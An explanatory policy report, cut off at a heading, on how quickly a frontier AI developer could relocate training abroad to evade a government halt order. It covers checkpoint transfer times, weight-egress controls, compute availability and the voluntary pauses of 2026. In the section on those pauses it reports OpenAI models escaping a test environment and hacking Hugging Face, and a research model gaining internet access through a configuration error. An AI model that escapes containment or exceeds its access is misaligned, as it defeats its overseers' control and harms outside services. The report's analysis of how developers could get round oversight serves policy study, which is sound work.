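# How quickly a frontier AI project could relocate training to another country

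## What relocating a training run means

A training run is the process, usually lasting weeks or months, by which a company uses data and computing power to produce an AI model. Relocating a run means stopping it in one country and continuing it in another. This matters mainly because a government that judged an AI system too dangerous to develop further could issue a halt order, a binding instruction to stop training or developing it. The order would affect only people and machines within that government's reach, so a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day) might try to continue abroad. The order would delay training by only two weeks if the developer could resume that quickly, but it would be much more effective if the move took a year.

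### How a frontier model is made

Training happens on a cluster, a large group of AI chips wired together to work on one run. The largest clusters hold tens of thousands of chips or more. A developer that moves will normally leave its cluster behind and need another one abroad, so the cluster is the part of the move that depends most on other people's plans.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large dataset, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. The chips divide up a batch of text, and each calculates how the model's parameters should change to improve its predictions. They then combine these changes over the network, update the parameters and start on the next batch, repeating the cycle many thousands of times. The slowest chips usually hold up the whole cluster. Pretraining therefore limits where the run can move, because the new cluster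 has to be large, tightly connected and reliable for long stretches.

Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's skills and behavior. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward those that scored well. A large part of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which separate groups of chips can do with less traffic between them, so post-training can run at a wider range of sites than pretraining. But the developer must also set up the practice environments, tools and scoring programs abroad.

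A developer moving a training run to another cluster mostly moves files. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they make up the trained model. Copying them is a matter of storage and bandwidth and adds little to the time a move takes, but they are the item a government would most want to keep in the country. The optimizer state is a set of running statistics that the training software keeps for each weight. The developer needs it to resume training exactly where it stopped, and it makes the files to copy several times larger. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state. Developers already save checkpoints regularly because chips fail, and a move would lose any training done since the latest one.

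### Three ways of carrying on abroad

"Moving abroad" covers several quite different things, and they differ most in how much hold the home government keeps.

In an offshore continuation, the same company carries on its work at a data center abroad while staying under its home country's law. Suppose a Californian developer shuts down a run in Texas and restarts it from the last checkpoint on chips that it rents in the Gulf. Its engineers still log in from San Francisco. The company, its bank accounts and its executives remain in the US, so US authorities can still fine or prosecute the company and its executives.

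In a full exit, the opposite extreme, the company moves its staff, money, chips and legal seat abroad so that its home government no longer has power over it. The same Californian developer would have to set up a new parent company in another country, move several hundred researchers and their families there, and secure financing and chip supplies that no longer depend on American firms. This is by far the slowest option, and it is hard to do quietly. It is disputed whether a US frontier developer could do it at all.

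A foreign takeover, in which a partner or affiliate abroad takes over the work, falls between these cases. For example, a developer might have already licensed its model to another country's national AI company, which keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers. After a halt order, the developer stops, but the partner continues post-training with its own engineers. The home government can punish the developer for any help it gives afterward, but the partner may have no duty to obey the order. An affiliate's position is less clear, because the home government can press the parent company to use its control over the affiliate. Progress would depend on the new team's skill, since people who have only hosted a model may know little about training one.

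*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of who operates data centers outside the United States, sets out two grounds for a state's legal authority. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim authority over conduct on its soil or conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A training run continued abroad therefore falls under both the host government, by territory, and the home government, by nationality. Even if the project leaves its home country entirely, that country may still claim authority over any researcher who remains a citizen.

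A government can declare a training run in another country illegal and still have nobody there who will switch it off. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government's claim over a run gives it control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

The home state can also exert control through the company that operates the data center. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries and found that US companies operated 18% of them. Weighted by investment, the US share was 48%, and it was 56% among projects with reported AI uses. If these figures are roughly right, a developer that left the United States could easily end up renting from a company still subject to US authority. The figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment stands in for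 computing power, and projects with no identified operator make up 36% of the total value.

### Relocation time and response time

Whether a halt order can hold depends on relocation time and response time. Relocation time is the time from the decision to move until training runs productively abroad. A cluster that crashes after a few steps does not count as productive training. Response time is how long a government needs to notice a move and stop it.

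If the developer resumes training abroad before its home government acts, how much it gains depends on the kind of move. After an offshore continuation, the home government can still order the company to shut down the foreign run, so its delay allows some weeks of unwanted training. After a full exit, it would have to persuade the host country to stop the run, and that country may have welcomed the company.

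Relocation time is shorter than the sum of its parts, because several of them can run side by side. While one team copies files, another can negotiate for chips and a third can arrange visas. One part has to wait, however. Bring-up, the work between getting access to a cluster and running stable training on it, cannot start in earnest until there is a cluster to work on. To a first approximation:

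relocation time = the longest of (copying), (finding capacity + bring-up) and (moving people)

In an invented example, copying the files takes one week, finding capacity eight, bring-up four and moving people six. The move takes twelve weeks rather than nineteen, because finding capacity and bring-up must happen one after the other, while the other steps overlap with them. Cutting two weeks from bring-up would therefore shorten the move by two weeks, but copying the files in a day would not shorten it at all. The formula is a little optimistic, since bring-up needs at least some experienced engineers, on site or connected remotely, and a delay in moving them can delay bring-up too.

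If the developer needs a license to send weights abroad, it has to wait for the license before copying them, which lengthens that chain of steps. A developer under a halt order might never receive one. Its legal relocation time would then be infinite, and the remaining question is how fast it could move if it were willing to break the law.

Preparation before the order arrives shortens a relocation more than anything done afterwards. A prepared site is a cluster abroad on which the developer's own training software already runs. In the example, the twelve-week chain would almost disappear if the developer had such a site and could free chips there within a week. The relocation would then take six weeks, the time needed to move people, or about one week if the staff could run the site from their old desks. A company can have a prepared site without planning to escape regulation, for instance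 if it already trains some of its models abroad because electricity is cheap there.

Relocation time starts when the company decides to move, which may be well before any government order. A developer that began a twelve-week move ten weeks before the order would need only two more weeks to finish, so the government would have to enforce the order within those two weeks.

### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, stopping a frontier training run was largely hypothetical. Since then, OpenAI has voluntarily paused parts of its training twice, and Anthropic has voluntarily postponed a pretraining run.

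In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This incident was one reason for the August pause. Another was early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reported a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime. The government seems to have been informed but not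 involved. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release.

OpenAI had tightened the security rules for its research clusters, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for staff to migrate them to environments that met the new standard. This is only a loose parallel to relocation, because the workloads were not moving to another country. Still, a developer that rebuilds its training environments abroad would face a similar job, probably with less familiar equipment.

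In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause ended on 1 October, when the company resumed RL training and its internal use of frontier models, so it began around 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause about five days later, on Friday 25 September, and TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT rischia lo stop* remarked that the news had gone almost unnoticed because it was inside the description of an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's account of the restart to 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. Outsiders were this slow to learn that training had stopped and restarted even though the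 company was willing to tell them, so a government without inspectors on site should not count on noticing a move quickly.

Anthropic's case concerns a run that had not yet begun. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described as a second part to his September call for a slower pace. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He denied that any incident prompted the delay, in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Smaller internal research continues, and Amodei warned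 that the delay will grow if security is not good enough by January, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported.

Outsiders cannot check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It adds that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post treats this as a reason to believe that something really moved, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

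Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, a developer that spent half a year relocating could lose its lead. That risk would discourage developers from relocating in response to a short halt. It would discourage them much less if the halt had no end date, because they would then lose the lead even if they stayed.

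As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a government ordering a developer to halt training, though such an order would not have to be public. The closest case is the US directive of June 2026, which concerned foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, not training, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026).

Others have asked courts to halt the development of new models. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction against the development of new OpenAI models (Walker and Lotz 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The ban would last until the company had adequate protections that third parties had approved, according to TecnoAndroid. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request but no ruling. In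 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco (UA.News, *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*). They want training of next-generation models suspended until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. Phil Aronyanu, who heads one of the four, said that any suspension must define which work has to stop, how anyone will verify compliance and what happens to violators.

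Amodei wants Congress to legislate. He discusses two options, capping the computing power that companies devote to new capabilities and banning training beyond set capability levels without adequate safeguards. He prefers the ban, with a federal agency setting the levels. Such a law would give the US government an explicit basis for a halt order.

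## Copying the weights, optimizer state and data

To resume a run abroad, a developer needs a checkpoint at the new site, along with the data and software for the rest of the run. The invented example in the previous section allowed a week for copying these, but a day is more realistic for a model trained mostly on text if a fast connection already links the two sites. Copying could take much longer if the developer needs large amounts of video, if the new site has no fast connection, or if the developer's own security rules restrict the transfer.

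### The size of the model files

A model's weights take up 1 or 2 bytes per parameter, depending on how precisely the developer stores them. One byte is usually enough to run the model, but developers normally keep a more precise copy for further training.

A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone, mainly because of Adam, the optimizer that most developers of large language models use in some form. At each step, the chips calculate a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set how far the weight moves. Each average takes 4 bytes, as does a high-precision master copy of the weight, which prevents rounding from wiping out very small updates, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter.

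Some published figures are slightly higher. *TierCheck* (2026) and *FastPersist* (2024), two papers on saving checkpoints faster, put the total at about 14 bytes per weight because they also count the 2-byte copy the chips use for calculations. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives at least seven times the size of the 2-byte weights, or at least 14 bytes per weight. A developer can recreate the 2-byte copy by rounding the master copy, so it needs to send only 12 bytes per weight. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one average per weight instead of two, which would reduce the figure to about 8 bytes.

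GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.ai, is designed to have roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its weights would take up 3 to 6 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes each), and a full checkpoint about 36 TB. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November, has 750 billion parameters, a quarter as many. Many large models reduce the computation needed to run them by using only a fraction of their parameters for any one piece of text, but the developer still has to copy all of them. GLM-5, for instance, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, as The Decoder's *Chinese AI lab Zhipu releases GLM-5 under MIT license* reported.

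OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. The closest thing to a figure is a mention of "multi-terabyte model weights" in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That is consistent with the example but does not narrow the size down much. The uncertainty has little effect on relocation time, because even a model ten times the size of GLM-5.5 would have a 360 TB checkpoint, which a fast connection would transfer in a working day.

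A developer might save time by sending the weights without the optimizer state, but researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm that would do. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) says the optimizer state is essential for restarting and a checkpoint cannot leave it out. *LLMTailor* says leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. The milder warning seems closer to the truth. Adam keeps two running averages, and with its usual settings one mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and the other the last thousand. A developer could therefore rebuild both by training cautiously for a while, though it would lose some computing time and risk destabilizing the run. Since copying the optimizer state takes less than an hour on a fast connection, few developers would bother to leave it behind. A developer that moves after pretraining has finished needs only the weights, because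 post-training can begin with a fresh optimizer state.

### How long the transfer takes

The basic calculation is:

transfer time = size in bits / usable bandwidth

At 8 bits per byte, the 6 TB of weights are 48 trillion bits, which a connection with a bandwidth of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries in 480 seconds, or 8 minutes. The table gives transfer times, calculated the same way, for larger files and for slower and faster connections. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB, and the 114 TB row is an estimate for a large text dataset.

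| What the developer copies | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | 1 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 6 TB | 80 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 seconds |
| Full checkpoint, 36 TB | 8 hours | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Text dataset, 114 TB | 25 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| Larger dataset, 1 PB | 9 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Usable bandwidth is always lower than the advertised speed, because other traffic shares the connection and the storage at both ends has to keep up. Distance also slows the transfer, because the sender has to wait for confirmation that data arrived. If a signal takes a tenth of a second to go there and back, a fully used 100 Gbit/s connection has more than a gigabyte in transit at any moment, far more than a single ordinary file transfer can handle. Engineers get around this by splitting the files into many parallel streams.

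Training software already divides checkpoints among the chips, so each machine can send its own share. *DataStates-LLM* found that the amount of checkpoint data per chip stayed almost constant across models of different sizes. A bigger model therefore has more data to send, but also more machines to send it. At 100 Gbit/s, the checkpoint takes 48 minutes to send, or about an hour and a half if only half the bandwidth is usable.

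International cables have more than enough capacity for a 100 Gbit/s transfer. MAREA, a submarine cable between Virginia and Spain completed in 2017 by Microsoft, Facebook and the telecoms company Telxius, had a design capacity of 160 Tbit/s, 1,600 times that rate. The largest cloud companies also run private networks between their data centers on different continents, and Amazon sells customers dedicated connections of up to 400 Gbit/s to its network. A developer moving between two regions of the same cloud company will probably find the bandwidth it needs already in place.

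A new data center outside those networks is harder to reach because a high-capacity international connection can take weeks or months to order and install. Cables can also break. In September 2025, damage to several cables in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud traffic through the Middle East, although Microsoft rerouted it and kept the service running.

Where the connection is poor, the developer can ship drives instead, much as Chinese engineers did when they carried training data to Malaysia. Solid-state drives that hold more than 100 TB are already on sale, so one could carry the whole checkpoint and about ten could carry a petabyte. If the journey takes two days from door to door, drives are faster for the 36 TB checkpoint only when the connection delivers less than 1.7 Gbit/s, and for a petabyte only when it delivers less than about 46 Gbit/s. Customs checks and the hours spent filling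 and reading the drives would lower both thresholds. A developer that cannot get a fast connection therefore loses only a few days.

### Training data

The developer also needs whatever data the rest of the run will use, and here the type of data matters a great deal.

Text training data takes up little space. The Decoder reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At 4 bytes per token, a common way to store them, that is 114 TB, or about three checkpoints. Training could start once the first portion arrived, because a run that reads 114 TB over 60 days needs an average of only 1.9 TB per day, which a 0.2 Gbit/s connection can supply. A checkpoint also records how far the run had got in its dataset, so the developer does not need to copy text that the model has already read.

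Image collections are somewhat larger. LAION-5B is a public list of links to almost 6 billion captioned images, which take up roughly 240 TB at reduced resolution. Copying them at 100 Gbit/s takes between 5 and 6 hours.

Video is the only type of data that could delay a move. An hour of high-definition video at 5 megabits per second takes about 2.25 gigabytes, so ten million hours would take 22.5 PB. Copying that would take three weeks at 100 Gbit/s and about two days at 1 Tbit/s. The ten million hours is only an illustration, since frontier developers do not say how much video they hold. They could also send much less data by copying video they have already converted into the compact form that the model reads. A developer that mainly wants to continue training a text and coding model could leave the video behind.

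For RL, the developer needs practice environments as well as data. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug for the model to fix, along with the tests that score the result. Ten thousand of these at 2 gigabytes each would take up 20 TB, less than the checkpoint. Size is rarely the problem, but an environment may depend on a database, a web browser or another service inside the old cluster, and a copy may not work until engineers reconnect them.

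OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of the work involved. The company first paused research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote that it restored a limited, more secure way of executing code "fairly quickly", then went through the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

### Software, other models and data that cannot leave

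A developer's code, including its training software, data pipelines (the programs that collect, clean and deliver training data) and evaluation tools, probably takes up gigabytes rather than terabytes. Like the RL environments, it can fail at a new site because it depends on particular storage addresses, user accounts and job schedulers.

If a second model scores the attempts in RL, the developer has to copy its weights too. The developer may also want to copy several older checkpoints in case the latest is faulty. Ten checkpoints of 36 TB each would take 8 hours to copy at 100 Gbit/s.

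Some data may have to stay behind for legal reasons. The European Union's data protection law restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area unless the destination offers adequate protection or the company adopts approved safeguards, such as standard contract terms. Since April 2025, US rules have barred or restricted bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and a few other countries. A license from a publisher or hospital may limit where the developer can store the data or which company can use it.

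These limits would affect post-training more than pretraining. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, and the developer could often drop a restricted collection and accept a somewhat weaker model in that subject. Post-training data may include customers' conversations, which fall more directly under privacy rules and the company's own promises. Renegotiating a license or arranging safeguards could take weeks, but the run could usually start without the disputed data. Whether the weights themselves may leave the country depends separately on export law.

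### Limits on outbound traffic

The calculations so far assume that a developer can use its full bandwidth, but leading developers have made it harder to send weights out of their clusters to guard against theft.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, such limits can slow a theft enough for the security team to notice and block it. At 100 megabits per second, for example, removing 6 TB takes five and a half days and removing a 36 TB checkpoint takes more than a month. Anthropic does not publish its actual limits, but it said that introducing them had forced it to work out how data was flowing out of its systems.

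Anthropic employees who want access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person, according to the company's detailed report on the 2025 measures. The February 2026 risk report adds that technical controls keep anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. Requests from unapproved network locations fail even with valid login details.

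OpenAI also requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights and restricts outbound traffic, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Dataconomy (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI keeps proprietary technology on offline computers and blocks internet connections unless someone has explicitly authorized them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends logging and theft detection at every stage from pretraining onward.

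None of these measures prevents a developer from copying its own model, since the developer sets the rules. Executives who had decided to move a run could have the limit raised and the transfer approved, probably within a day. But they would need the help of several employees, and the approvals and traffic logs would leave a record. That record could help a government prove later what happened. It would help stop the copying only if someone alerted the government during the few hours the copying takes.

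Extending the project's security protections to the new site would probably take longer than the transfer. Anthropic requires outside partners that host its models to have protections equivalent to its own, including audit logs, penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and safeguards against dishonest staff. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, notes that Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it takes on computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

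The companies do not say how long it takes to approve a new site. The best available comparison is OpenAI's migration of its Astra workloads, which was still unfinished about a month after the Hugging Face incident. The company spoke of "great cost and delays". This suggests that approval would take a careful developer weeks. A developer in a hurry could skip much of the work, but would risk losing its weights to a thief or the host government.

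Fully isolated networks would slow copying more. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In the May 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. If training ran on such networks, someone would have to carry the files out on physical drives, which would add days to a move and give an inspector something more definite to look for than a burst of network traffic.

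A government could make these controls bind the developer too by requiring someone outside the company to approve any transfer of weights abroad. Anthropic already requires two people to agree before anyone gets access, so the main change would be making one of them an outsider. The outsider would also need some assurance that the company had no other way to move the files.

Such a rule would not affect copies that are already abroad. The February risk report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have data centers in many countries, so the weights of released models may well be on foreign servers. OpenAI also places models in data centers abroad through partnerships with other governments. It has said that nobody there gets access without its direct approval, which protects the weights from the host but would not stop OpenAI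 from using them there. The copying time for post-training a released model could therefore be zero. A halt order would more likely target an unreleased model still in training, which the developer would have to copy.

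## How much computing a run needs and what counts as available

Once its files are abroad, a developer needs chips to continue the run. The number depends on how much of the run remains and how soon the developer wants to finish. The developer will almost certainly have to use chips that already exist, because a large data center takes more than a year to build.

### The length of a run

Training consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Dividing that number by the speed of the cluster gives the length of the run:

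run length = total operations / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, other chips and repairs. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

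In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run that size would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s working in 16-bit at 40% utilization, or about 29 days on 500,000. The 40% is a common assumption rather than a measurement. On the smaller cluster, the run would take 193 days at 30% utilization and 116 days at 50%.

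Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some developer has therefore probably trained a model with more computing than Grok 4 without publishing a figure. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to train its Mythos model, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months in 8-bit at 40% utilization. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, uses the same figure and attributes it to "probably Mythos 5". Neither estimate is based on a disclosure by Anthropic, and they may not be independent of each other.

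The table gives the length of each run at 40% utilization.

| Run | 100,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s | 500,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 16-bit | 145 days | 72 days | 29 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, 8-bit | 188 days | 94 days | 38 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, 16-bit | 376 days | 188 days | 75 days |

Finishing a half-completed run takes half the time of a full run, or the same time on half the chips. If a halt order interrupted the larger run at its midpoint, the developer could finish it in 8-bit precision on 100,000 H100s in 94 days. If the order came when the run was 90% complete, finishing would take 19 days. A government that acts only once a model looks dangerous will therefore often be trying to stop a run that needs rather little computing to finish.

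These weeks come on top of relocation time, so after an offshore continuation they give the home government longer to act.

A reasonable working estimate is that finishing a half-completed training run of 2026 size would take 100,000 H100-equivalents about three months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s, so about 40,000 GB200s would be enough. This estimate will soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written in late 2025, projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held.

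### From announced to idle capacity

Headlines about data centers mix up several measures of capacity. Announced capacity is what a company says it will build. Built capacity is what the finished buildings could hold, whether or not they have chips and electricity yet. Powered capacity is the chips that are installed and switched on. Contracted capacity is what customers have reserved, and idle capacity is powered but not being used. A chip can be both contracted and idle if a customer pays for it but leaves it unused.

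OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, shows how much these can differ. OpenAI planned to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts (GW) but dropped the expansion, leaving a plan for 1.2 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Those figures include cooling and other overheads, and the computers account for 824 megawatts (MW) of the 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track how much of that 824 MW is running. On 28 July 2026 the site's status was as follows.

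| Capacity at Abilene | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Announced (after OpenAI dropped the expansion) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Built | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Powered | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| Powered and open to another tenant | none | none |

All eight buildings had their roofs on, but workers were still fitting out four of them. Oracle, which owns the chips, said on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Every chip on the site serves OpenAI. Nobody has published how many are idle at any moment, and probably nobody outside the two companies knows.

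Even careful observers misjudge when finished data centers get power. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the institute pushed back its date for the third and fourth buildings by nearly two months, because Oracle had implied in a post that only the first two were operating. Elon Musk said a new grid connection would supply almost a gigawatt to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, but the utility did not confirm the figure. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, adds that it is unclear how many of the company's chips around Memphis are running and how many are installed without electricity.

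Announced capacity is the least reliable figure, because a developer relocating this year can use only capacity that has power. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that large users have asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, and that the state's regulator expects much of that load never to arrive. The same caution applies to the large announcements in the Gulf and Asia.

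### How tight the market was in late 2026

Chips became harder to rent through most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing October data from the price tracker Ornn, reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the older H100. A Russian report on data from the same tracker, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% and 54%. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, so either set of figures points to a shortage. H100 rents first fell to about 23% below their January level and began to recover only in the spring.

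Cloud providers described the same shortage. An executive of Nebius, which rents out Nvidia chips, said on 21 October that he expected the company to sell all the capacity it opens in 2027, and the head of its competitor Crusoe said H100s were renting for more than in 2023, according to 고, in *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. Both men sell computing and had nervous investors to reassure, but the rental data support their claims.

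Signs of excess supply appeared in late November. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to others for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. Musk disputes that Anthropic is pulling back. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

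It is too early to say how far this will go. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX only brought small customers' prices into line with what large ones already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Musk says rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but still rising for large, tightly connected training clusters, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). He has an interest in making that claim. If he is right, the easing does little for a developer that wants to move pretraining, which needs the large clusters that are still scarce.

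The easing may go further outside the United States. Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese companies had been the largest clients of data centers in Southeast Asia, and one Singapore-based group complained that it was hard to find enough other clients outside the US. An American developer renting chips in the region would help these operators meet the requirement.

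Large blocks of computing also take time to obtain. Google agreed on 5 June to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX and was due to start using them four months later, in October, according to Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*. Buying chips is not clearly faster, since Epoch AI assumes a chip is first used between six weeks and six months after Nvidia sells it. Building a data centre from scratch is much slower. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months from land clearing to operation.

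### Freeing chips that are already in use

A developer that cannot find idle chips can look for chips doing less urgent work, and its own are the quickest to free. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with use over that year split roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Taking 100,000 away from customers would cut its serving capacity by a little over a tenth. A developer could also delay experiments, because the final training run uses only part of its research computing, as Denain and Wu point out in an article for Epoch AI. That would slow future progress but not reduce immediate revenue.

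A developer that displaces its own work gives up roughly what the chips could otherwise earn. Renting 100,000 H100s for 94 days would cost about $620 million at the $2.74 an hour that EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported for mid-October deals. Large clusters cost more. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for just over 220,000 chips, according to Heffernan, or nearly $8 an hour for each chip. At that rate, the same rental would cost about $1.8 billion, though this is somewhat too high because some of Anthropic's chips are newer than the H100. Either sum is small beside the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026.

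The developer may not need to turn customers away. A halt order on training would free up its clusters at home, and unless the order also covered serving customers, the developer could use those clusters to answer foreign customers' requests and use its foreign chips for training. Some customers' contracts require their data to stay in a particular region, and distance makes answers slightly slower. Otherwise, the swap would have few drawbacks and might take only days, plus the time needed for bring-up. The wording of an order therefore matters, because a ban on training alone would let the developer use chips at home to free up chips abroad.

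Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI notes that the developer may not control those chips, in which case it could not reassign them to training. The chips it does control may be spread across many sites, because separate groups of chips can serve customers without fast links between them. There appear to be no public figures for how much computing capacity OpenAI or Anthropic controls in any one place abroad.

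If the developer has too little computing of its own, a cloud provider could displace other tenants to make room for it. Contracts are the main obstacle. Either side can end SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period. Those deals cover American sites, and foreign contracts may be stricter or looser. A provider unwilling to wait could pay a tenant to leave. Compensating Google for three months at its contract price of $920 million a month would cost about $2.8 billion, on top of the developer's own rent. Amazon gives customers on its discounted "spot" rate only two minutes' warning before it takes their machines back, but such customers rarely occupy a large training cluster. A provider would also have to consider what its remaining customers would think.

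Chip owners will put their chips to a different use if they are paid enough. Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1, which xAI built for its own Grok models.

Finally, a developer could combine several smaller blocks. The Chinese developer Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware. Five clusters of that size would add up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Small blocks are also the part of the market where rents are falling. However, the developer would have to negotiate several contracts, perhaps with different companies, and prepare its software at each site. The blocks would suit RL, but pretraining across them would depend on techniques for training over slow links, which is still harder than training in one place.

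### Why idleness is the wrong test

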